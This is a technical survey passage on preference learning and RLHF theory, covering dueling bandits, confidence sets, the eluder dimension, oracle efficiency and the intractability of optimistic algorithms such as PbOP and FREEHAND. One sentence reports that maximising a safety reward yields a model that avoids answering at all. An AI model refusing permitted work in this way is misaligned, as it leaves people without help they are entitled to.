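# Computational intractability and oracle-efficient algorithms in preference learning with general reward classes

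## Learning from comparisons, and what it means to assume an oracle

Preference learning is machine learning from comparisons, in which a person, or sometimes a program, picks the better of two options. Recommender systems, search ranking and the fine-tuning of language models all use comparisons, mostly because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score either one. In language-model training, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

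Theoretical work on preference learning studies how few comparisons a learner needs and how much computation it takes to use them well. For rich sets of candidate functions, such as neural networks, many of the algorithms that need the fewest comparisons require a search over functions that nobody knows how to carry out efficiently. Researchers usually handle this by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that performs the search.

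### The comparison protocol

*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) sets up the problem in a simple and general form. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees a context $x$, picks two actions $a$ and $b$ out of $K$, and observes only which one won. For a language model, the context is a prompt and the actions are responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses a multi-step version, in which a response is a trajectory built one token at a time. The learner observes a comparison only at the end, between two whole trajectories that start from the same prompt.

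For each context, the preference function gives the probability that action $a$ beats action $b$. Saha and Krishnamurthy assume almost nothing about this function beyond consistency (if $a$ beats $b$ 70% of the time, $b$ beats $a$ 30% of the time). This allows cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, so no single action is best. A later section covers their benchmark for that case, best-response regret, along with their algorithm.

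Most of the literature rules cycles out with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every action a reward $r^*(x,a)$ and sets

$$\mathbb{P}(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 5 means more than 99%. Only gaps matter, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The curve also flattens at the ends, so an action that wins nearly every duel produces nearly the same data whether the gap is 8 or 10. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, measure the flattening by a constant $\kappa$, the largest inverse slope of $\sigma$ over all pairs of actions. With rewards between −5 and 5, $\kappa$ can exceed 22,000, and several earlier regret bounds are proportional to it.

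The learner does not know $r^*$, so it chooses a candidate from a function class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks of one architecture. The standard assumption is realizability, meaning that $r^*$ is in $\mathcal{F}$. A later section covers the case where it is not.

Regret measures the learner's performance. In the Bradley-Terry setting, with $a_t^*$ the best action in round $t$, it is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( r^*(x_t,a_t^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r^*(x_t,a_t) + r^*(x_t,b_t)\big] \Big).$$

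Regret counts both actions in the pair, so a learner that compares the best action with a terrible one still incurs half the gap between them. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round goes to zero.

Language-model training usually has a different target. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that pure reward maximisation tends to wreck a model: the policy that maximises a "safety reward" is one that avoids answering at all. (A policy is a rule that assigns each context a distribution over actions.) The KL-regularised objective therefore charges the policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training:

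$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a \sim \pi}\big[r^*(x,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. A small $\beta$ lets the policy produce responses that the reference model would almost never give.

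### Why the learner must explore

A small example has one prompt, three responses A, B and C, and a function class with two members, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Both functions give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, but $f_1$ gives C a reward of −1 while $f_2$ gives it 2. The true reward function in this example is $f_2$.

A learner that starts with $f_1$ and always compares the two responses that look best will compare A with B forever. A wins 73% of those duels under both functions, so they can never distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$, and the learner loses 1.5 units of reward every round (C is worth 2, and A and B average 0.5). About ten duels between A and C would usually be enough to tell the functions apart, because C wins 12% of them under $f_1$ and 73% under $f_2$.

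A randomised policy would eventually try C by chance, but this can take extremely long. Xie and colleagues prove this for Online DPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function, and the online version repeatedly fits a policy to all the comparisons so far, then draws both of the next responses from that policy. Their example has only two actions. For small $\beta$, there is a reference policy under which, with constant probability, every policy from the first $\tfrac{1}{2}\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. At $\beta = 0.01$, this is about 134,000 rounds.

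This is a worst case because the reference policy in the proof gives the better action very little probability. When an existing dataset covers the good responses, Xiong and colleagues draw one response of each pair from the reference policy and add no deliberate exploration.

### Confidence sets, optimism and the eluder dimension

The classical way to explore on purpose starts from the confidence set, the members of the class that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. Write $L_t(f)$ for the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons seen before round $t$ if $f$ were true. Then

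$$\mathcal{F}_t = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L_t(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L_t(g) + b_t \Big\}.$$

For a finite class, a margin $b_t$ of order $\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$ keeps the true function in the set in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example, duels between A and B leave both $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the set indefinitely.

Optimism means choosing the action that looks best under the most favourable member of the set:

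$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_t} f(x_t, a).$$

Since $f_2$ is still in the set, C looks best and the learner tries it. Either C turns out to be good, or the learner removes $f_2$ from the set.

To learn from comparisons, the learner must choose an informative pair. The algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues picks the pair that maximises $\hat f_t(a) + \hat f_t(b) + \omega_t(a,b)$, where $\hat f_t$ is the best-fitting function and $\omega_t(a,b)$ is the largest disagreement between any two functions in the confidence set about the reward gap between $a$ and $b$. In the example, with $\hat f_t = f_1$, A against B scores 1, A against itself scores 2, and A against C scores 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, so the learner plays A against C.

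How fast this works depends on how many times the class can spring such a surprise. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, introduced a measure of exactly that. Call an action $a$ $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if two members of the class nearly agree on all the earlier ones, $\sum_i (f(a_i)-g(a_i))^2 \le \varepsilon^2$, and still differ at $a$ by more than $\varepsilon$. In the form that *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) uses, the eluder dimension is the length of the longest run of surprises:

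$$\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon) = \max\big\{ d : \text{some } a_1,\dots,a_d \text{ has each } a_t \ \varepsilon\text{-independent of } a_1,\dots,a_{t-1} \big\}.$$

For comparisons, we apply the definition of eluder dimension to pairs of actions and their reward gaps. The two-function example has dimension 1, because one accurate observation of C's reward gap identifies the true function. Regret bounds for optimistic algorithms are typically $\sqrt{\dim_E \cdot \log|\mathcal{F}| \cdot T}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

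The upper bound is therefore useful only when the eluder dimension is small. For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, it is roughly $d$. But *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives a class whose eluder dimension grows in proportion to the number of actions $n$, even though its VC dimension, the usual measure of difficulty in supervised learning, is only 1. A class of this kind arises when each function marks one action as good and all the others as worthless, so a learner may have to try nearly all of them. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an eluder dimension exponential in the input dimension for a single ReLU neuron, the basic unit of many neural networks. A large eluder dimension makes the upper bound useless but does not prove that optimism fails. However, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming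 the Monster Every Context*, cite a case in which optimism over a general class never achieves sublinear regret.

### What "efficient" can mean

Papers in this area call algorithms efficient in three senses, and it is easy to read one as another.

An algorithm is statistically efficient if it needs few comparisons, regardless of how much computation it uses. It runs in polynomial time if all of its computation, including any subroutines, takes polynomial time. It is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each oracle call is counted as a single step, however long the call actually takes.

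A modest amount of data can be enough to identify a good function in a class too large for any computer to enumerate. For example, networks with 100 weights, each either on or off, form a class with $2^{100}$ members, or about $10^{30}$, but regret bounds depend on the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 69.

*Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) compares algorithms for the ordinary contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a numerical reward for its chosen action. These algorithms cover nearly every combination of statistical efficiency, oracle efficiency and practicality. Regressor Elimination achieves the optimal regret, of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$, but goes through the whole function class in every round. RegCB needs only least-squares fits, but its regret can grow linearly in the worst case. ILOVETOCONBANDITS is statistically efficient, with optimal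 regret, and oracle-efficient, with few oracle calls. However, its oracle must find the best classifier for arbitrary weighted data, which is intractable even for simple classes, so the algorithm cannot be run as written and implementations use heuristics instead.

Learning from duels was in a similar state. According to Saha and Krishnamurthy, Dudík and colleagues, who introduced the contextual version in 2015, gave an intractable algorithm with optimal regret and another that was tractable given an oracle but had regret of order $T^{2/3}$, where $T^{1/2}$ is possible.

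### Four oracles

The algorithms in the following sections rely on four kinds of subroutine, which differ both in what they return and in the data on which their guarantees hold.

An online regression oracle predicts outcomes one at a time. In round $t$ it receives an input $z_t$ (here a context and a pair of actions), outputs a prediction $\hat y_t$, and then sees the outcome $y_t$. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, require that

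$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(y_t - \hat y_t\big)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(y_t - f(z_t)\big)^2$$

for every sequence, including one that an adversary picks in response to the predictions. This strength is useful because a learner's own choices depend on its past data, and so its inputs are never independent draws. Under realizability the bound also limits the total squared distance between the predictions and the true function. For a finite class $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ can be as low as order $\log|\mathcal{F}|$.

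The offline regression oracle works on a batch. It takes $n$ independent examples, with contexts from a fixed distribution and actions from a fixed rule, and returns a function $\hat f$ satisfying

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(z) - f^*(z))^2\big] \le \mathcal{E}(n)$$

with high probability, where $z$ comes from the same distribution as the examples. For a finite class the error can shrink like $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$. Simchi-Levi and Xu stress that this is the weaker assumption, since one can convert any online oracle into an offline one. It also leaves room for imperfect training: the fit may come from stochastic gradient descent, provided that $\mathcal{E}(n)$ includes the optimisation error. The price is that the guarantee is an average. A function that is off by 1 on one percent of the inputs has a mean squared error of only 0.01, and if those inputs contain the best response, the average conceals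 the mistake that matters.

A likelihood oracle returns the member of the class under which the observed comparisons are most probable. If $a_i^+$ won and $a_i^-$ lost in comparison $i$, then

$$\hat f = \arg\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_i \log \sigma\big(f(x_i,a_i^+) - f(x_i,a_i^-)\big).$$

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) assumes such an oracle and requires it to return the global maximum for any dataset. This guarantee concerns only optimisation. A separate theorem bounds how far $\hat f$ is from the true reward, and that bound depends on how the learner collected the data. The optimisation problem is concave for linear rewards, so standard methods solve it, but it is not concave for neural networks.

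An RL oracle takes a reward function and returns a near-optimal policy for it. It uses no comparisons at all, though in a multi-step environment with unknown dynamics it may need a great deal of interaction. Xiong and colleagues define the single-step version for the KL-regularised objective, where the optimal policy has a closed form:

$$\pi_r(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,a)/\beta\big).$$

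The formula's constant of proportionality is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses. Xiong and colleagues call the oracle "information-theoretical" and set the computation aside in their theory. In their experiments, they approximate the policy by training.

None of the four oracles explores. If the data contain only duels between A and B, then $f_1$ fully satisfies the online, offline and likelihood requirements, and an RL oracle given $f_1$ will return a policy that favours A. The surrounding algorithm must still collect comparisons that involve C.

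Assuming an oracle moves the hard computation into a subroutine whose work is not counted in the algorithm's running time. For example, in online regression over a general finite class $\mathcal{F}$, the general-purpose method that Simchi-Levi and Xu discuss has excellent prediction error but does work proportional to $|\mathcal{F}|$ in every round. An algorithm that calls this method $T$ times is oracle-efficient, but for the 100-weight network it is as infeasible as enumeration.

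The assumption is still useful if people can already carry out the subroutine tolerably well. Least squares has a closed-form solution for linear classes, and gradient methods at least apply to it for networks, whereas they do not apply to a search through a confidence set. The subroutine's error then appears as an explicit term in the regret bound. In Foster and Rakhlin's main theorem for ordinary contextual bandits, regret is of order $\sqrt{KT \cdot \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$, so a worse regression method raises the bound at a known rate. The theorem requires a valid bound on $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$, though, and a falling training loss does not provide one. A later section covers what trained reward networks do provide.

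## Optimistic planning over confidence sets, and why it cannot be run

Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP) extends optimism to multi-step tasks and very general function classes. Chen, Zhong and colleagues introduced it in *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) and proved that it needs few comparisons. They report no experiments, and nobody knows how to run the algorithm as written when the class is a set of neural networks.

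### The setting

A task has $H$ steps. At each step the learner sees a state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state according to an unknown transition model $P^*$. In each of $T$ episodes the learner chooses two policies, runs each once, and finds out only which trajectory the annotator preferred.

Let $f^*(\tau,\tau')$ be the preference function for two trajectories, and let $f^*(\pi,\pi')$ be its average when policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ produce the trajectories. Chen and colleagues do not assume the Bradley-Terry model. They assume that $f^*$ belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$, that $P^*$ belongs to a class $\mathcal{P}$, and that some policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every other policy. Regret is the win probability that the learner gives up:

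$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \big[f^*(\pi^*,\pi_t) - \tfrac12\big] + \big[f^*(\pi^*,\pi_t') - \tfrac12\big] \Big).$$

For a language model, the transitions are trivial because choosing a token just appends it to the text, so the parts of PbOP that learn $P^*$ matter for robots and games instead.

### PbOP line by line

Before the first episode, the learner sets a radius

$$\rho = 8 \log\big(2T\,\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{F},1/T)/\delta\big).$$

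Here $\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon)$ is the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every function in $\mathcal{F}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them on all inputs. If $\mathcal{F}$ is finite, the covering number is at most $|\mathcal{F}|$.

Each episode starts with a least-squares fit to the past comparisons, where $o_s$ is 1 if $\tau_s$ won and 0 if $\tau_s'$ won:

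$$\hat f_t = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{s<t} \big(f(\tau_s,\tau_s') - o_s\big)^2.$$

The confidence set contains every function whose predictions on the past pairs are close to those of the fit:

$$\mathcal{F}_t = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \sum_{s<t} \big(f(\tau_s,\tau_s') - \hat f_t(\tau_s,\tau_s')\big)^2 \le \rho \Big\}.$$

The bonus for a pair of trajectories is the largest disagreement about it between two members of this set:

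$$\omega_t(\tau,\tau') = \max_{f,g \in \mathcal{F}_t} \big|f(\tau,\tau') - g(\tau,\tau')\big|.$$

The learner then fits a transition model, puts a confidence set around it and computes a second bonus. Similar algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning check a transition model by how well it predicts the value of the next state. PbOP never observes a reward, so for each state and action it instead uses the function of the next state on which the models in the confidence set disagree most. The size of that disagreement is the transition bonus, and $\omega^P_t(\tau)$ adds it up along a trajectory.

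Next comes the set of policies that no other policy clearly beats:

$$\mathcal{S}_t = \Big\{ \pi : \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f_t(\tau,\tau_0) + \omega_t(\tau,\tau_0) + \omega^P_t(\tau) + \omega^P_t(\tau_0)\big] \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ for every policy } \pi_0 \Big\}.$$

The expectation is over trajectories $\tau$ from $\pi$ and $\tau_0$ from $\pi_0$, simulated in the fitted transition model. A policy stays in the set if it at least ties with every other policy when all uncertainty is resolved in its favour.

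Finally, the learner picks the two policies in $\mathcal{S}_t$ with the largest total bonus,

$$(\pi_t,\pi_t') = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi' \in \mathcal{S}_t} \mathbb{E}\big[\omega_t(\tau,\tau') + \omega^P_t(\tau) + \omega^P_t(\tau')\big],$$

runs both of them and adds the result to the data.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, both candidate functions give A a 73% chance against B. They disagree about C, which A beats 88% of the time under $f_1$ and 27% under $f_2$. The bonus is therefore 0.61 for A against C and for B against C, and zero for A against B. Suppose the current fit is $f_1$, and consider only policies that always give the same response. B is ruled out because A is favored over it and the bonus for that pair is zero. C has a fitted chance of 12% against A, but the bonus raises this to 73%, so C is kept. The learner therefore compares A with C. A duel between B and C would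 be just as informative, but B is already known to be worse than A.

The constants in the theory are conservative. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius for this two-function class is about 90, and each duel between A and C adds about 0.37 to the squared distance between the functions. The wrong function therefore stays in the set for about 240 duels, although ten are usually enough to tell the two apart.

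### The regret bound

Chen and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T \le \tilde O\Big( \sqrt{d_{\mathcal{P}}\, H\, T \log(\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{P}}/\delta)} + \sqrt{d_{\mathcal{F}}\, T \log(\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{F}}/\delta)} \Big),$$

where $d_{\mathcal{P}}$ and $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ are the eluder dimensions of the two classes at scale $1/T$, $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{P}}$ and $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{F}}$ are their covering numbers, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

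The radius of the confidence set grows with the covering number, because a larger class has more functions that could fit the data by chance, and the learner needs a larger radius to be sure of keeping the true function. If the true function is kept, $\pi^*$ stays in $\mathcal{S}_t$. The two chosen policies are also in $\mathcal{S}_t$, so neither can lose to $\pi^*$ by much more than the uncertainty about that comparison. Because the learner picked the most uncertain pair in $\mathcal{S}_t$, the regret in an episode is at most a constant times that pair's bonus.

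The eluder dimension enters when the proof adds up these bonuses, because it limits how often a large one can occur.

The numbers of states and actions do not appear in the bound. For preference functions linear in $d$ features, the second term is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, which a lower bound in the same paper shows is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The first term exceeds its lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

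The regret bound is much weaker when the preference function is logistic, because the paper's bound on the eluder dimension then grows with the square of the ratio between the curve's steepest and flattest slopes. With rewards between −5 and 5, this ratio is about 5,500. The regret bound depends on the square root of the eluder dimension, so it grows by about the same factor.

### A class of $2^{100}$ functions

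The class of networks with 100 on-or-off weights has about $10^{30}$ members. For 1,000 episodes its radius is about 640, only about seven times the radius of 90 for the class of two functions. The regret bound depends on the square root of the logarithm of the class size. That logarithm is about 69 here, so it contributes a factor of about 8.

The computation depends on the class size itself. To find the bonus for one pair of trajectories by enumeration, the learner must evaluate each of the roughly $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ networks and check whether it lies in the confidence set. It doesn't need to compare every pair of networks, because the largest disagreement is the highest prediction minus the lowest. A machine that evaluates $10^{18}$ networks per second would take about 40,000 years.

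The example makes the statistical bound look a little better than it is, because the bound also depends on the eluder dimension, which can be far larger than 69. The logarithm of the class size can also be large. For networks with a billion 16-bit weights, it is about 11 billion, so a bound based on counting functions would be vacuous for any realistic number of comparisons.

### What blocks each step

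Enumeration is the most naive method, so it is worth asking where better ones fail.

The least-squares fit is the easiest part. For a neural network, the problem is non-convex and gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to find the best fit, but people routinely train networks this way.

The bonus is harder to compute. For a network with weights $\theta$, the learner must find the highest and lowest values of $f_\theta(\tau,\tau')$ over all weights that keep $f_\theta$ inside the confidence set. Both the objective and the constraint are non-convex in $\theta$, so gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum. If it finds two functions that disagree by 0.3, the bonus is at least 0.3, but another pair in the set may disagree by more. Underestimating the bonus is harmful because the proof relies on bonuses large enough to keep $\pi^*$ in the policy set. In the example, a search that missed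 $f_2$ would give C a bonus of zero, and the learner would discard the best response without trying it.

The learner also needs this bonus for every pair of trajectories that two policies might produce. It could sample pairs, but each sampled pair would still require its own search.

Checking whether a single policy belongs to the policy set $\mathcal{S}_t$ means finding the policy that does best against it, which is already a planning problem. The last step of PbOP searches over pairs of policies that pass this check. For transitions, the learner must also maximise over all functions of the next state, and it uses the maximisers as targets in later regressions.

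The policies are unusually complicated. Ordinary planning uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state. This works because the value of what happens next doesn't depend on how the learner reached that state. But an annotator who judges whole trajectories may care about the combination of an early action and a late one, so the best action can depend on the entire history. In a task with two states, two actions, ten steps and a fixed starting state, an ordinary policy has to specify 19 actions and a history-dependent policy 349,525.

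In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues call PbOP "computationally inefficient due to non-Markovian feedback", meaning feedback that depends on the whole history. They suggest looking for an efficient algorithm in a relaxed version of the setting. A later section covers attempts to reduce trajectory preferences to ordinary reinforcement learning.

That explanation covers only the difficulty caused by the policies. A one-step task with three responses has no history, and checking each response against all three takes nine comparisons. With a neural reward class, the learner would still have no reliable way to compute the bonuses.

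### Pessimism over the same sets

A learner with a fixed dataset can't test an optimistic guess, so it should do the opposite and avoid options that the data say little about. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called FREEHAND. It fits a reward function $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood and keeps the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all reward functions whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the best. It then returns

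$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)] \Big),$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed distribution over trajectories, preferably one from which the dataset came. The second term cancels any constant added to the reward, which comparisons can't reveal.

Suppose the dataset contains only duels between A and B, and $\mu$ always gives B. In the worst case, A is 1 better than B and C is 1 worse than B, so the learner returns A. An optimistic learner with the same data would try C.

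With $n$ comparisons, FREEHAND returns a policy that falls short of any target policy by at most order $C\kappa\sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)/n}$. Here $\mathcal{N}$ is closely related to the covering number, $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope of the preference curve, and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the target policy. The eluder dimension does not appear in the bound because the learner does not explore. If the data do not cover the target policy at all, $C$ can be infinite, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

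The minimum over $\mathcal{R}$ has the same difficulty as PbOP's bonus, and here it is nested inside a maximum over history-dependent policies. Zhan and colleagues call this step "computationally hard in general" but do not prove it. They propose replacing the constraint with a penalty for poor likelihood, then training a policy network and a reward network against each other by gradient ascent and descent. They do not test this version, and their theorem applies only to the exact solution.

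Later offline work builds on the same scheme. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates it and allows the class to be neural networks. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts an uncertainty penalty to get a lower bound on a policy's true value.

When annotators compare single actions instead of whole trajectories, Zhan and colleagues use a variant of FREEHAND that avoids the minimum. It fits the advantage of each action (how much worse it is than the best one) by maximum likelihood and takes the action with the highest fitted advantage. The guarantee requires that the data cover the states and actions of the optimal policy, that they include comparisons with all the alternative actions, and that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare.

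### Linear classes

Confidence sets are easy to handle when the reward is linear, $r_\theta(\tau) = \langle \theta, \phi(\tau)\rangle$ for a known list of $d$ features $\phi(\tau)$. Maximum likelihood is then ordinary logistic regression. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a confidence set in the shape of an ellipsoid:

$$\big\{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|_{V_t} \le \rho_t \big\}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top, \qquad x_s = \phi(\tau_s) - \phi(\tau_s'),$$

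with $\|x\|_V = \sqrt{x^\top V x}$. The most favourable member of this set for a new pair with feature difference $x$ has a closed form:

$$\max_{\theta}\, \langle\theta,x\rangle = \langle\hat\theta_t,x\rangle + \rho_t \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

The last term is large when few past pairs differed in the direction of $x$. Computing it takes about 10,000 multiplications when there are 100 features and $V_t^{-1}$ is already in memory.

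This makes optimism practical when there is a short list of actions, because the learner can evaluate the formula for every pair. In a multi-step task it still has to search over policies. If $\phi(\pi)$ is the average feature vector of a policy's trajectories and $\pi'$ is the policy to compare against, the learner must solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \langle\hat\theta_t,\phi(\pi)\rangle + \rho_t\,\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

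Without the norm, the objective would be a sum over steps and dynamic programming would solve it. The norm grows with distance from $\pi'$ in any direction, which makes the objective convex, and maximising a convex function is difficult because it can have many separate peaks. Gradient ascent on $|x|$ between −1 and 0.9, started at 0.5, stops at 0.9 and never reaches −1, where the function is larger. Here the peaks lie at deterministic policies, and a task with two actions, ten states and ten steps has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies.

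Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) must solve the same maximisation in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm chooses all its policy pairs before collecting any human feedback, each time taking the pair whose average features differ most in the directions not yet covered. The number of human comparisons then depends on the number of features, not the number of states. They say that choosing the pairs accounts for most of the computation and suggest using gradient ascent, but their theorem assumes that the maximum is found exactly.

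### What is proven to be hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems, such as logical satisfiability, for which nobody has found one. A proof of NP-hardness is much stronger evidence that a problem is intractable than the lack of a known fast algorithm, and the literature on optimism sometimes fails to distinguish the two.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) considers a simpler setting with a finite number of states, known transitions and a numerical score for each trajectory. It observes that the optimistic step is a convex maximisation and cites a result that such problems are NP-hard in general. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues later wrote that this paper had shown the step to be intractable even in this small setting, which goes further than the original argument. Convex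 maximisation is NP-hard in general, but the instances that arise in the optimistic step could still be easy. A hardness proof for the step would have to turn any instance of some NP-hard problem into a task and a dataset whose optimistic policy reveals the answer, and neither paper does this.

There is a simple argument that no method can search over functions quickly for every class. Suppose a logical formula has 100 variables, and each setting of the variables defines a reward function that gives A zero and gives C the share of clauses that the setting satisfies. The class also contains a function that gives both responses zero. Before any data arrive, the confidence set is the whole class. The largest disagreement about the reward gap between A and C is then 1 exactly when some setting satisfies the entire formula, so computing the bonus solves the satisfiability problem.

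This doesn't show that bonuses are harder to compute than a least-squares fit, because the fit can require solving the same puzzle. If C had won every duel so far, the best fit would be the function that gives C the highest reward. A later section describes how to compute such widths by repeated regression. We also can't conclude much from the argument about the networks that people actually train, since classes built from logical formulas are worst cases. For neural reward classes, there is currently no procedure with a guarantee for computing PbOP's bonuses or FREEHAND's minimum, but none of these papers proves that one can't exist.

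Efroni and colleagues avoid the convex maximisation by adding random noise to the fitted reward, then using dynamic programming to plan as if the noisy reward were the true one. This increases their regret bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{SA}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. For ten states and two actions, the factor is about 4.5.

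## Choosing duels with an online regression oracle

PbOP has to find the largest disagreement inside a confidence set many times in every episode. MinMaxDB, the algorithm of Saha and Krishnamurthy, needs only predictions from an online regression oracle, which estimates how often each action beats each of the others. The algorithm then solves a small convex problem to turn these estimates into probabilities for playing each action. It is for one-step tasks with a short list of actions, where it achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for any class that the oracle can predict well.

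### The question that Dudík and colleagues left open

The problem goes back to *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015). The learner has a set $\Pi$ of policies, each of which assigns one action to every context, and should do as well as the best of them. Since preferences can be cyclic, there may be no policy that beats all the others, so the learner aims for a "von Neumann winner", a random mixture of policies that wins at least half the time against every policy in $\Pi$. Such a mixture always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games.

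One of their algorithms, SparringEXP4.P, runs two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. One copy picks $a$ and the other picks $b$, and after the duel the winning copy receives a reward of 1 and the losing copy −1. The regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}$, even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. However, the time and memory SparringEXP4.P needs are proportional to the number of policies.

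Their other two algorithms, SparringFPL and ProjectedGD, spend the first $m$ rounds on duels between random actions, compute an approximate von Neumann winner from the results, and play it for the rest of the run. To avoid going through the policies one by one, they compute the winner with a classification oracle, which takes a cost for every action in every past context and returns the policy with the lowest total cost.

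With $\Psi = \log(|\Pi|/\delta)$, the mixture computed from $m$ random duels has per-round regret of order at most $K\sqrt{\Psi/m}$. Exploration can add up to $m$ to the total regret, and the remaining rounds add up to about $TK\sqrt{\Psi/m}$. These two terms are equal when $m$ is of order $(KT)^{2/3}\Psi^{1/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. At this rate, halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

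Both algorithms are oracle-efficient, but they can require a very large number of oracle calls. With ten actions, a million rounds, $2^{100}$ policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for SparringFPL is about 50 billion calls, ignoring constant factors.

Saha and Krishnamurthy showed that one algorithm, MinMaxDB, can be both computationally efficient and optimal in its regret. MinMaxDB requires realizability, whereas Dudík and colleagues assume nothing about how preferences arise, and it uses an online regression oracle instead of their classification oracle. Saha and Krishnamurthy say the two oracle models are too different to compare directly.

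### Duels as a zero-sum game

For each context $x$, the preferences form a $K \times K$ matrix with entries

$$f^*(x)[a,b] = 2\,\mathbb{P}(a \succ b \mid x) - 1.$$

This is the advantage of $a$ over $b$, its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. An advantage of 0.4 means that $a$ wins 70% of the time. The matrix is skew-symmetric ($f^*(x)[b,a] = -f^*(x)[a,b]$), so its diagonal is zero. It is therefore the payoff table of a zero-sum game in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column.

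Best-response regret uses this game as its benchmark. If the learner draws both of its actions independently from a distribution $p_t$, then

$$R_T^{\mathrm{BR}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{q}\; q^\top f^*(x_t)\, p_t,$$

where $q$ ranges over all distributions on the $K$ actions. An imagined opponent knows the true preferences and the learner's distribution, and picks the best reply in every round. The opponent doesn't know which actions the learner will actually draw.

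Saha and Krishnamurthy use the matrix of rock-paper-scissors to show why this matters. In the order rock, scissors, paper, it is

$$f^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

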